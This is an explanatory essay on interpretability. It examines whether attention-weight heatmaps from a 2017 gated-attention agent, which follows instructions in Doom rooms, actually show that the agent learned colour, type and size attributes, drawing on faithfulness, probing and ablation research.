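# Do attention weights show that a multimodal agent has learned object attributes?

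## Instruction-following agents, attention and what an explanation must do

Attention weights are numbers that a neural network computes as it runs to set how much each part of its input or intermediate results counts in the next step. Researchers like to plot them because a plot of what a network weights heavily looks much like a plot of what it has learned. In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to walk through a simulated 3D room to the object named in an instruction, such as "Go to the green torch". They concluded that a visualisation of its attention weights "indicates that the agent learns to recognize objects, color attributes and size attributes". Their introduction uses the stronger verb "shows" for a similar claim.

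The agent may well have learned all of this. Whether the plots are evidence that it did depends on what the weights act on and what the agent does with the result.

An agent here is a program that repeatedly takes in an observation and picks an action. A multimodal agent takes in more than one kind of input, here images and language. Chaplot and colleagues built their rooms on the first-person shooting game Doom. At each time step, the agent receives the instruction and its view as raw pixels, and it can turn left, turn right or move forward. The room holds five objects, one of which fits the instruction. The agent earns a positive reward for reaching that object and a negative one for reaching any other, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. Some versions of the agent learned by imitating correct moves instead. Nobody labels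 anything in the image as green or as a torch. If the network links the word "green" to the green things in view, which researchers call grounding, it does so only because training favoured that link.

The agent processes the image and the instruction separately. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, produces a stack of feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one feature is present at each place. Training determines the feature, which might be a vertical edge, a patch of green or something with no name in English. Another network turns the instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. From the embedding, the agent computes an attention vector of 64 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature map, and multiplies each map by its number. The plots show this vector, and the claim is that it reveals knowledge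 of attributes, meaning properties that an instruction can name, such as colour, type and size.

### Which features count, and which places count

"Attention" covers two different operations. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, classify methods by what the weights select. Channel attention selects among feature maps, which determines what to attend to, while spatial attention selects among positions in the image, which determines where. *Understanding Attention* (2020), which covers people as well as machines, makes much the same distinction. In its terms, spatial attention picks a location, and feature attention picks a property such as colour and applies it across the whole scene. Someone waiting at a baggage carousel can watch the hatch where the cases come out, or look for anything red anywhere on the belt.

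The formulas differ too. In Guo and colleagues' notation, a channel gate is Y = sX, with s = Sigmoid(MLP(GAP(X))). The network averages each feature map in X down to one number, passes the averages through a few small layers, uses a sigmoid to convert each result to a value between 0 and 1, and multiplies each map by its own value. Self-attention, a common kind of spatial attention, is Softmax(QK)V. Q and K are vectors computed from the input, and how well they match gives each position a score. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of another set of vectors, V. All 64 channel gates can be close to 1 at once because the sigmoid is applied to each result separately, whereas increasing the softmax weight at one position reduces the weight elsewhere.

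Chaplot and colleagues use a channel gate but compute its values from the instruction instead of the image. The attention vector for "Go to the green torch" is therefore the same whether or not a green torch is in view.

The contrast is easier to see in a toy example where an image has four locations, a network has two feature maps, and we know what each map detects.

| | Green torch | Red torch | Green pillar | Bare wall |
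|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map that responds to green | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Map that responds to torch shapes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

For "Go to the green object", a gate might multiply the green map by 1 and the torch map by 0.1. This shrinks the torch values to 0.08 and leaves the green values unchanged at both green objects, so the gate selects a property regardless of place. Attention weights over places instead select a location. If the green torch gets a weight of 0.7 and the other three objects get 0.1 each, the weighted average is 0.72 for green and 0.64 for torch shapes. The result comes mostly from one place and includes every property there, so an observer cannot tell from the weights whether the colour mattered, or the shape, or neither. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a study of models that read images and write text, describes such cases, in which the attention map highlights the right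 region but the text gives the wrong attribute.

Transformers, the network design behind today's language models and many robot policies, use weights over positions. Each layer contains many attention heads, which work in parallel and compute their own weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for one head as softmax(QᵀK/√d), where d is the size of the head's vectors and each entry of the result is the weight that one position puts on another. *Transformers Meet Visual Learning Understanding* (2022) accordingly lists the vision transformer under spatial attention. In a model that reads both text and images, a position can be a word or an image patch, so a head can put weight from the word "torch" onto a patch. A low weight means less than a gate at 0, which removes a feature everywhere. A position that one head skips can still reach the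 output through another head, because the layer adds the heads' results together. Findings about transformer heads therefore need an argument before they can be applied to the 64 gates, and vice versa.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation of a model is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. Suppose a driver says she turned down a side street because the main road was jammed. Her explanation is plausible, but if she
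turned out of habit, without checking the traffic, it is not faithful, and her passenger cannot tell this from her answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's own example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model may then be the worst possible outcome.

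They conclude from this that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) say that a faithful measure must represent the true reasoning behind a decision, but they test this by asking whether the weights fall on words that a human reader would judge relevant, which measures plausibility. A viewer does much the same when convinced by a heatmap in which one column lights up for every instruction about pillars. A model may rely on a cue that no person would choose, and a faithful explanation would then look wrong.

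Because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg do not require perfect faithfulness. They want to know how faithful the explanation is, for which model and which inputs. Researchers have also disputed what attention has to do to count as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argue that weights can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

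### Encoded and used

A model's internal state encodes a property if somebody can read the property out of it. The model uses the property if changing that information changes what the model does. For example, a garage's job sheet may record the colour of every car that comes in, but a mechanic replacing the brakes does not use it, and would do the same work if someone changed "blue" to "red" on the sheet.

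Researchers usually find out what a state encodes with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network on which a probe would be misleading. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, computes i + j, i + j + k, and k, and outputs a weighted sum of these values with weights 0, 1 and 0. Given 2, 3 and 4, it computes 5, 9 and 4 and outputs 9. Replacing the 5 with 500 doesn't change the output, because that value has a weight of 0. Yet a probe would recover i + j from it perfectly, which could mislead researchers into thinking that the network adds i and j first and then adds k to the result.

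Networks that learn from data can also carry information they do not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes could read a property with high accuracy even though the task did not require it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as evidence that a property is present, but not that the model relies on it. Showing that the model uses a property requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input or the internal state. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes an intervention that removes a property from the internal state and measures the effect on the main task. Barez and colleagues point out that a null result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

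Some current robot policies encode which object an instruction names but usually don't act on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the object named in the instruction. Probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly from two policies, but those policies still went for the old object in 86.5% and 96.5% of simulated trials. Information can also influence an action without controlling it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one policy's attention followed an object to its new place and that this information influenced the arm, but the arm still mostly reached for the old place.

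### From the plot to the claim

The inference from Chaplot and colleagues' plots to their conclusion has four steps.

1. The attention weights differ according to the attribute word in the instruction.
2. The image features that those weights act on detect that attribute.
3. The agent's action depends on this.
4. The plot shows all of it without distortion.

The plots are most relevant to the attribute words, because the attention vector depends only on the instruction. For the same reason, a difference between vectors is weak evidence by itself, since two different sentences will almost always give different vectors even in an untrained network with random weights. To support the claim, the differences must follow the attribute. Some of the 64 numbers should stay much the same across "green torch", "green pillar" and "tall green torch", and should change when "red" replaces "green". A vector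 that followed sentence length or word order would also vary, but this would not be evidence about colour.

The attention vector contains no information about what the feature maps detect. If one number is high whenever the instruction mentions a pillar, training has tied that word to that map, but the map may respond to pillars, to tall vertical edges, or to several things at once. Chaplot and colleagues describe the idea that trained maps detect attributes such as colour and shape as the "intuition" behind their design. A plot of the attention weights cannot test that idea, because the weights are computed from text. Barez and colleagues set a much higher bar for saying that a unit stands for "blue". The unit must respond strongly to blue and hardly at all otherwise, and manipulating it must push the model's outputs towards or away from blue. They add that many units fail because they respond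 to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated.

An agent can also use a word successfully without anyone knowing which attribute it has attached to the word. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, trained a similar agent on single words. Some were nonsense words such as "dax", which always went with one colour and one shape, say a black pencil. The agent could therefore succeed in training whether it took "dax" to mean black or pencil. The researchers then tested it with a pencil in another colour and a black object of another shape. Agents that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose the object that matched in colour. Of the three training regimes the researchers compared, only one with twenty shape words and no colour words produced a clear preference for shape.

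Such a network may detect something narrower than colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines an agent trained to reach a yellow line. Changing only the random seed could switch the agent's preference from colour to shape, and the study traces this behaviour to the arbitrary RGB channel through which the agent learned to detect its goal. Similarly, Chaplot and colleagues' instructions mention yellow keycards and yellow skull keys but never a yellow torch or a yellow pillar, so a map that responded only to yellow keys might have worked as well for their agent as one that responded to yellow.

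Even if a map detects green and its gate is open, the agent may not use it. Later layers process the gated maps, so a map's influence depends on its gate, its own values and the weights in those layers. A gate of 0.9 on a map with near-zero weights in the later layers can matter less than a gate of 0.2 on a map with large ones. The paper's best evidence that actions depend on attributes is how often the agent reached the right object, including for combinations of attribute and object that it had not met in training. This is good evidence that something in the agent distinguishes objects by their attributes, but it doesn't show that the gates that light up in the heatmap are responsible. Testing that would require changing those gates and observing where the agent goes, and Chaplot and colleagues report no such intervention.

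The plots also involve choices. In the heatmap, which shows numbers as shades, Chaplot and colleagues grouped the rows by object type and then by colour, and drew red boxes around the entries that fitted an attribute. These choices are reasonable, but they make a pattern that follows attributes much easier to see than one that follows, say, word order. The paper also uses t-SNE, which reduces 64 dimensions to two. It keeps near neighbours close but shows larger distances less accurately.

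## How the gated-attention agent computes its attention vector

The vector in those plots comes from a short branch of the network, which meets the image branch in a single multiplication.

Chaplot and colleagues pass the image, which is 300 pixels wide and 168 high, through three convolutional layers, the first with 128 filters and the other two with 64 each. The output, x_I, is a stack of 64 feature maps. With the filter sizes they report and no padding at the edges, each map is a grid of 17 by 8 cells, and each cell responds to a patch of the image 44 pixels across. The layers replace negative values with zero, so each value in x_I is either zero, meaning the feature is absent from that place, or positive, meaning it is present to some degree.

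The instruction goes through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that takes in one word at a time and updates a running summary. Here the summary is 256 numbers long, and its final state is x_L. One linear layer and a sigmoid turn these 256 numbers into 64:

a_L = h(x_L) = sigmoid(W x_L + b)

This is the attention vector. W and b are weights that the agent learns in training. The agent copies each element of a_L across a whole 17-by-8 grid, which gives a block of numbers M(a_L) of the same shape as the image features, and multiplies the two blocks entry by entry:

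M_GA = M(a_L) ⊙ x_I

The gate therefore multiplies every cell of map i by the same factor, a_L[i]. This can reduce the map's values but cannot move anything within it. If a green object appeared on the left of the map, it still does, and the agent needs its position to steer.

The agent flattens the gated maps into a list of 8,704 numbers. A linear layer reduces them to 256, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory, combines these with what the agent saw earlier in the episode. The last layer gives a probability for each of the three actions. Chaplot and colleagues got their best results by training the whole network with A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which several copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared set of weights. They used 16 copies.

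The idea of gating came from *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (Dhingra, Liu and colleagues, 2016), which describes a network that fills in a missing word by consulting a document. For each document word d_i, the network averages the question words, giving more weight to those that match d_i best. It then multiplies d_i by the resulting vector q̃_i, element by element (d_i ⊙ q̃_i). On a set of questions about news stories, multiplying the two vectors gave 68.0% accuracy, against 64.5% for adding them and 63.7% for concatenating them (joining them end to end). The Doom agent keeps the multiplication but drops the matching step, in which each document word helps determine its own gate.

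### Two maps and three objects

Suppose the network has only two maps, one for green and one for pillars, and the policy moves the agent toward the object with the largest sum of gated values.

| Object | Green map | Pillar map | Sum for "green pillar", gates (0.9, 0.9) | Sum for "green object", gates (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green pillar | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.53 | 0.89 |
| Green torch | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
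| Red pillar | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

For the green pillar, the first sum is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.53. With both gates open, the object with both properties has clearly the highest sum. Closing the pillar gate gives the two green objects nearly equal sums and the red pillar a much lower one, which is correct because either green object fits the instruction.

The example works because the policy adds the maps, but the design doesn't require this. If the next layer subtracted the green map from the pillar map, gates of (0.9, 0.9) would give −0.09 for the green pillar, −0.72 for the green torch and 0.63 for the red pillar. The agent would walk to the red pillar, but a plot of its attention vector would look the same.

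### One vector per instruction

The agent computes its attention vector from the instruction, without using the image, so a trained agent has one vector for each of the 70 instructions in the Doom task. Replacing the GRU with a table of these vectors would not change the agent's behavior. If random noise replaced the convolutional network's output, the agent could no longer do the task, but plots of the attention vectors would stay the same.

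Images shape the attention vectors during training. The learning signal for a gate is the sum, over all the cells of its map, of the map's value times the effect that changing the gated value would have had on the outcome. A gate therefore tends to rise for "pillar" if strengthening its map helped the agent when the instruction mentioned pillars. A trained vector is related to vision only indirectly, because it reflects what each map was useful for, given how the later layers were using it at the time.

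An agent can reliably find a green torch without any visible trace of "green" in its text vectors. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained agents with the same kind of gate in a Doom room with seven objects. One agent read the instruction with a GRU. Another received an arbitrary code for each instruction, so "green torch" and "green pillar" had no more in common than any other pair. Both reached the right object in 80% of episodes on the instructions they had trained on. The GRU's internal vectors, taken just before the gate, grouped by colour and shape, while the vectors the other agent learned for its codes were almost uncorrelated with each other. However, the arbitrary codes cannot extend to a new instruction, because it has no code.

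### The only route from words to actions

The gated maps are the policy's only input that depends on the instruction. So if an agent at the same spot in the same room goes to the torch when told "torch" and to the pillar when told "pillar", its attention vectors for the two instructions must differ. High accuracy therefore already guarantees that the vectors vary with the instruction, and a heatmap can add only which gates differ.

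This is specific to the agent's design. *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment* (2018) describes House3D, a set of simulated houses, and agents that use a similar gate. One of these agents also passes the target directly to the LSTM, so it might still go to the right room even if all its gates were stuck at 0.5.

Because the attention vector is the only route from the instruction to the later layers, it also has to carry parts of the instruction that do not name a property of any object, such as "largest" in "Go to the largest object." Which object is largest depends on the others in the room, and a cell that responds to a patch 44 pixels across cannot compare two objects on opposite sides of a 300-pixel image. The later layers have to make the comparison, and only the pattern of gates can indicate that it is needed. Some gates may therefore work as a signal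 to the policy. For example, turning down a map that is active in every room, such as one that responds to the floor, would indicate the kind of instruction without selecting any attribute. A reader of the heatmap could not distinguish such a gate from one that selects green things.

### The Doom task and what the agent achieved

The 70 instructions combine five types of object (torch, pillar, keycard, skull key and armour) with four colours, two heights and the superlatives "largest" and "smallest". Some name only one property, as in "Go to the red object". Sixteen descriptions appear in both word orders, such as "tall green torch" and "green tall torch". Chaplot and colleagues trained the agent on 55 instructions and held out 15 with combinations of attribute and object it had not seen.

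An episode ends when the agent touches any of the five objects, or after 30 steps. According to Chaplot and colleagues' conference slides, the reward is 1 for the correct object, −0.2 for a wrong one and 0 otherwise. In easy mode, the agent starts at a fixed place, facing the objects in a row. Medium mode scatters the objects but keeps them all in view. In hard mode, the agent and the objects start at random places, so the agent may have to turn around to find any of them.

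The baseline is an agent without a gate. It flattens the image features, attaches the 256 instruction numbers to the end of the list and passes everything to the same policy network. The two agents are about the same size, at 3.39 million parameters with the gate and 3.44 million without. Under A3C, they reached the correct object in these shares of 100 episodes:

| | Easy, trained | Easy, held-out | Medium, trained | Medium, held-out | Hard, trained | Hard, held-out |
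|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Concatenation | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The held-out columns are better evidence about visual attributes than the attention vector is. To score well there, the agent has to pick one object out of five from the pixels, and it can't rely on a memorised routine because it never trained on those instructions. An agent could produce a sensible-looking vector for a held-out instruction and still walk into the wrong object.

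An average of 0.73 is compatible with partial knowledge. The slides give a total of 18 objects, which the instruction list implies are six torches, four pillars, two suits of armour, three keycards and three skull keys. Suppose the instruction is "green torch" and the game picks four different wrong objects at random, with equal probability, from the 16 that are not green torches. An agent that ignored "torch" and went to any green object would still be right about 67% of the time, and one that ignored "green" and went to any torch about 59%. The easy-mode score of 0.81 is above both figures, but the margin is smaller in hard mode, where the time limit probably caused some failures. The paper gives a single average for all the held-out instructions, which doesn't show whether the agent handled colour, type and size equally well. The result is good evidence that the agent uses attributes it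 sees, but weaker evidence that it uses each attribute the instruction names.

In easy mode, the concatenation agent, which has no gates and no attention vector to plot, found the correct object for unfamiliar combinations 80% of the time. This was one percentage point away from the gated agent's result, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 episodes per figure. Whatever the gated agent learned about attributes in easy mode, the concatenation agent apparently learned about as well in a different way. The gate did help when the agents learned by imitation. On held-out instructions in easy mode, the gated agent scored 0.81 against 0.71 with one algorithm and 0.85 against 0.73 with another. But even 0.71 is far above the 0.2 expected from walking to an object at random.

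The large gap in hard mode does not contradict this. The concatenation agent scored 0.24 there on the instructions it had trained on, so it had hardly learned the task, and its 0.12 on held-out instructions is weak evidence about attributes in particular. It probably struggled because concatenation makes the two inputs harder to combine. The first layer after concatenation can only add the words' contribution to the image's, whereas a gate makes the effect of a green patch depend on the word "green" from the start. *House3D*'s developers chose a gate for a related reason. They expected that a short instruction vector attached to a very long image vector would be hard to optimise.

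Later work confirms that agents can do without the gate. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (2023), Lin, Azaman and colleagues trained a concatenation agent on 20 combinations of colour and shape and tested it on five others. It reached the success criterion on the trained combinations after about 67,000 episodes and on the held-out ones after about 95,000. Hermann, Hill and colleagues had already reported an agent without this gate that could follow new combinations of familiar words, in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017). Their agent learned nothing from reward alone in millions of episodes, and began to learn only when it also had to predict such things as the next image and the words of the instruction.

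### Reruns, rivals and criticism

Chan and colleagues came closest to replicating the results, by running the original A3C code in hard mode. After 150 million frames, their agent scored 0.73 on trained instructions, compared with the published 0.83, and 0.71 on held-out instructions, compared with 0.73. They describe this as a failure to reproduce the results on a limited computing budget. For the question of attributes, it is closer to a success, because the held-out score is the one that matters and it was almost the same. They also trained a nearly identical gated network with a different algorithm, which relabels failed episodes. If the agent walks to a blue torch by mistake, a program adds a copy of the episode in which the blue torch was the goal. This agent reached 0.83 on trained instructions after 16 million frames, when the A3C agent was still at 0.09. A gated agent's performance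 therefore depends heavily on the training algorithm, and the performance gap between gating and concatenation may too.

The gate's advantage varies in other environments. *Guided Feature Transformation (GFT)* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of combining words and images while keeping the rest of the agent fixed. In its 3D world, on commands such as "Please go to the chair", the agent succeeded 74.2% of the time with the gate and 73.4% with concatenation, with standard deviations of more than three points. *Attention Based Natural Language Grounding by Navigating Virtual Environment* (Sinha, B and colleagues, 2018) found a bigger difference in a 2D grid world, where the agent succeeded in half of the episodes with the gate and a tenth with concatenation. Its Doom figures for both methods all match the 2017 figures exactly, so they are probably not a second measurement.

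Yu and colleagues also criticize the design most directly. The gate is a restricted form of FiLM, a method that multiplies each feature map by one number and adds another, both computed from the text. Like FiLM, it always works on the same 64 maps, so a single set of features has to suit every command. Their own method lets the command mix the maps before scaling them, and it raised the success rate on those 3D commands to about 85%. They take this as a sign that the original features do not easily fit the variety of commands. If they are right, that counts against the intuition that individual maps detect attributes, which *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021) still repeated years later. The fixed set of maps also makes the gate tempting to plot, because each number always belongs to the same map. Once the command can mix the maps, a heatmap can no longer show a single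 number for each map.

A gate can also attach a word to the wrong feature. In *House3D*, agents had to find a type of room, such as a kitchen, using colour images. After training on 20 houses, the gated LSTM agent did better than the concatenation agent in those houses but worse in new ones. The researchers attribute this result to colour patterns that happened to mark the right rooms in the training houses.

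Chaplot, Lee and colleagues (2019) used the Doom rooms again in *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*, where they trained agents both to follow instructions and to answer questions. They left the words "red" and "pillar" out of the training instructions but kept them in the questions. In easy mode, without extra labels, the 2017 gate scored 0.27 on instructions with those words and concatenation scored 0.33. The ability to combine familiar words in new ways did not extend to using a word learned in one task for another. Their new design, which scored 0.86, has one feature map for each word in the vocabulary and a first gate that is 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 otherwise.

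Plotting a gate like that would reveal nothing, so the researchers displayed the feature maps, which lit up roughly where the red things or the pillars were. The 2017 plots lack this evidence about vision, but it still needs careful interpretation. The map for "smallest" lit up at the smallest object, and the researchers concluded that the network compares sizes. But each cell of those maps covers only 36 pixels, too few to compare objects at opposite ends of a row. The map may instead respond to kinds of object that are usually small, such as skull keys.

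Sinha and colleagues also examined the gated agent's instruction vectors. In a two-dimensional projection, adding "red" to "torch" moved the vector in a different direction from adding "red" to "keycard". In their own agent, which uses the instruction to compute maps over image positions, the two directions were nearly parallel. To test whether such directions affect behaviour, they built a vector for "small green tree" in the 2D world by adding and subtracting the vectors of other instructions. When they gave it to their agent in place of a real instruction, the agent went to the small green tree. None of these groups reports a similar experiment on the 64 gates of the Doom agent.

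## What the heatmap of attention values shows

Chaplot and colleagues drew the attention vectors as a grid. Each row is an instruction and each column is one of the 64 dimensions, so the shade of a cell shows the value of one gate for one instruction. The first group of rows holds the instructions that name no type of object, such as "Go to the red object", and each later group covers one type. An asterisk marks every held-out instruction.

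Chaplot and colleagues found that dimension 18 corresponds to armour, dimension 8 to skull keys and dimension 36 to pillars. No dimension is high for every row of the first group. They take this as a sign that the model recognises "object" as a word for anything of the right colour. They also report that the vectors for held-out instructions follow the attributes in the same way. In the slides for their talk, they add labels for torches and for blue, red, green and yellow.

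### Noise and repeated words

With 64 columns and many ways to group 70 instructions, a reader could find patterns even if the values were random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper's own experiment used a language model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive.

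Chaplot and colleagues report no test against chance, but readers can calculate the odds from their list of 70 instructions. Three of these name armour ("armor", "red armor" and "green armor"). If the values in a column were independent noise, any three instructions would be equally likely to have the three highest values. There are 70 × 69 × 68 / 6 = 54,740 ways to choose three, so the chance that the armour instructions have the highest values would be 1 in 54,740 in a given column and about 0.1% in at least one of the 64 columns. For the four skull key instructions, the chance in a given column would be 1 in 916,895, and for the 13 pillar instructions about 1 in 47 trillion.

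The researchers might have been just as impressed by a column for keycards, or by one in which the armour instructions had the lowest values. Allowing for such alternatives raises the chance to about 0.3%. The calculation assumes that the named instructions rank highest in their columns, which the researchers' reading suggests, but they do not give the numbers.

Noise is therefore a poor explanation. It was never very likely, because the values in a column are not independent. All 70 instructions end with the noun, which is the last word the GRU takes in before the agent computes the gates. In the extreme case where this word alone set every value, in some arbitrary way unrelated to the images, each of the six final nouns (counting "object") would come out highest in about a sixth of the columns, or roughly 11 of the 64. Every grid would then contain about 11 columns for armour, whereas noise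 would produce such a column in one grid out of 850.

*The Dead Salmons* treats this as the harder kind of false positive, in which an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network, so the useful comparison for the Doom agent is an untrained encoder. Columns for colour are somewhat better evidence of learning than columns for type, because the colour word comes earlier in the sentence and the GRU has to retain it through the later words. In "red short pillar", for example, the colour comes two words before the end.

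Even if training produced every one of these columns, the vector may only encode which words are in the instruction. For example, dimension 36 could be high for "pillar" only because the instruction contains that word.

Only the missing column for "object" doesn't fit the view that the vector simply repeats the instruction's words. A list of those words would have an entry for "object" just as it has one for "pillar", whereas training on reward would do little to make the network open a gate for a word that applies to everything in the room. The missing column therefore favours the view that reward shaped the vector, but only weakly, because 28 instructions contain "object" and random values would almost never be high for all of them either. The researchers also looked only for high values, and a dimension that was low for all 28 would have marked the word equally well.

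### Gate × feature × weight

Suppose that training did produce the column for pillars. Its effect on the agent still depends on what comes after the gate. The first layer of the policy computes 256 sums, each of the form

z = Σᵢ aᵢ Σₚ wᵢₚ xᵢₚ + c

Here aᵢ is the gate for map i, xᵢₚ is the value of that map at place p, wᵢₚ is the weight that the layer gives to that value, and c is a constant. Each map therefore contributes gate × feature × weight, added up over its 136 places. The heatmap shows the gate and leaves out the other two factors. Some invented numbers for a single place show how much they matter:

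| | Gate | Feature | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent map | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Map that the next layer almost ignores | 0.9 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| Map that counts against an action | 0.9 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Active map with a nearly closed gate | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first three gates would have the same shade in the heatmap. The fourth gate would look unimportant, although its map contributes far more than the first two.

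The absolute size of a gate value has no fixed meaning either. If one network has a gate of 0.9 for pillars and 0.3 for everything else, a second network with gates of 0.09 and 0.03 and feature values ten times as large would compute the same products. Its agent would walk to the same objects, but its column in the heatmap would look almost blank. Readers can compare values within a column, because the feature map stays the same, but they can't tell which map matters more by comparing a bright cell in one column with a dim cell in another.

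A gate can vary with the instruction even when its map is dead (zero for every image). Such a gate receives no learning signal, but all 64 gates read the same GRU state, which keeps changing as the other gates learn. Once the GRU separates "armour" from the other nouns, some gates on dead maps will probably separate it too. Dimension 18 isn't necessarily an accident, because gates on active maps do get a learning signal, and a strong, clean column is more likely than not to belong to a map that helped the agent. But the heatmap can't distinguish such a column from one that belongs to a dead map.

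Transformers have the same problem, since their attention weights also multiply other quantities, called value vectors, before the network adds up the results. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes little to the output. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) also account for direction by multiplying a token's attention weight by the length of its value vector relative to the output, and by the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. A token with a negative cosine pushes against the output, much as a negative weight does in the Doom policy.

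To test the formula, they removed the tokens that different measures ranked as most important and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Across four language models, raw attention weights were the worst at identifying the tokens that mattered, and the full formula was the best. The main comparison excluded tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry almost no meaning. The algebra also applies to the Doom agent, but the numerical results don't, because the weights in these tests are over positions.

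Even if the map behind dimension 36 responded only to pillars, that would not show how much the agent relies on it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) examined image classifiers and found that removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In networks trained on one small image dataset, the more selective maps tended to matter less, with a rank correlation of −0.43. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. Removing a unit that responded to beds barely changed overall accuracy but greatly damaged recognition of classes related to beds.

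The reply seems right, and it applies here because only 13 of the 70 instructions mention pillars, so an average over all 70 could hide a large effect on those 13. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which reviews this dispute, adds that removing a single unit can understate its role, because other units may carry the same information.

### Zeros, negative values and suppressed attributes

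In *FiLM*, Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple 3D shapes. The network uses the question to compute a multiplier and a shift for each feature map, and both can take any value. The multipliers ranged from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at 0, so the network often shut off or nearly shut off whole maps. 36% of the multipliers were negative. The next step in the network sets negative values to zero, so a negative multiplier can let through the parts of a map that a positive one would block. In a heatmap of these multipliers, cells at both ends of the scale would mark strong effects.

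When Perez and colleagues replaced each multiplier with its average over the training set, accuracy fell by 65.4 percentage points. The same change to the shifts lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. This is direct evidence that the trained network relied on the multipliers as a group, but not that the task required them. A network trained from the start with every multiplier fixed at 1 lost only 1.5 points, because it learned to use the shifts. A version with multipliers limited to between 0 and 1, like the gates of the Doom agent, scored 95.9%, the same as the version with fixed multipliers.

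They then displayed one feature map before and after the multiplication. The map seemed to respond to both grey and brown objects. Questions about particular colours changed its values at objects of those colours, while questions unrelated to colour did not change it. So a column with high values for "grey" could belong to a map that also responds to brown, and readers could not tell this from the column.

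Results from the same network are also a reason to be cautious about the held-out rows of the Doom heatmap. Perez and colleagues trained a version on pictures in which cubes came in four colours and cylinders in four others. It answered 98.3% of questions correctly on such pictures, but 75.6% when the two shapes swapped colours. They concluded that it had partly memorised combinations of shape and colour. They then built the multipliers and shifts for "How many cyan cubes are there?" by adding and subtracting those of three familiar questions. On the questions where they could do this, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. The values the network itself produced for new combinations of familiar words were therefore not the best available, and a heatmap of them would not have shown this.

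The Doom heatmap's basic convention does not hold in the second model. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent called IMAGINE, which moves around a 2D world and grasps or feeds the things it finds. IMAGINE uses the gate from the 2017 paper but receives a list of features for each object instead of pixels, so the researchers know exactly what each gate multiplies. One feature is 1 if the object is a dog, another is 1 if it is a cactus, and so on.

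When a goal mentions a dog, the gate for "dog" closes and the gates for the other types open. A dog then gives 1 × 0 = 0, and a cactus gives 1 × 1 = 1. The later layers learn to treat the 0 as a match. Colas and colleagues admit that this "might not be intuitive for humans", but it identifies the right object. Someone who read their plot the way Chaplot and colleagues read their own would conclude that the agent attends to everything except dogs.

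In preliminary tests of a simpler network, Colas and colleagues found no significant difference between the gate and concatenation, and they kept the gate because they could interpret it. That seems reasonable for their agent, whose gates multiply known quantities, but the Doom agent's gates multiply maps that nobody has labelled.

High values can also fall on things that the text doesn't mention. The 2019 agent of Chaplot and colleagues computes a second gate from the whole sentence, with one value per word. For the question "Which is the smallest blue object?", this gate is high for "torch", "pillar" and "skullkey". The question names none of these objects, but the pattern is sensible because they are possible answers that the agent has to choose between.

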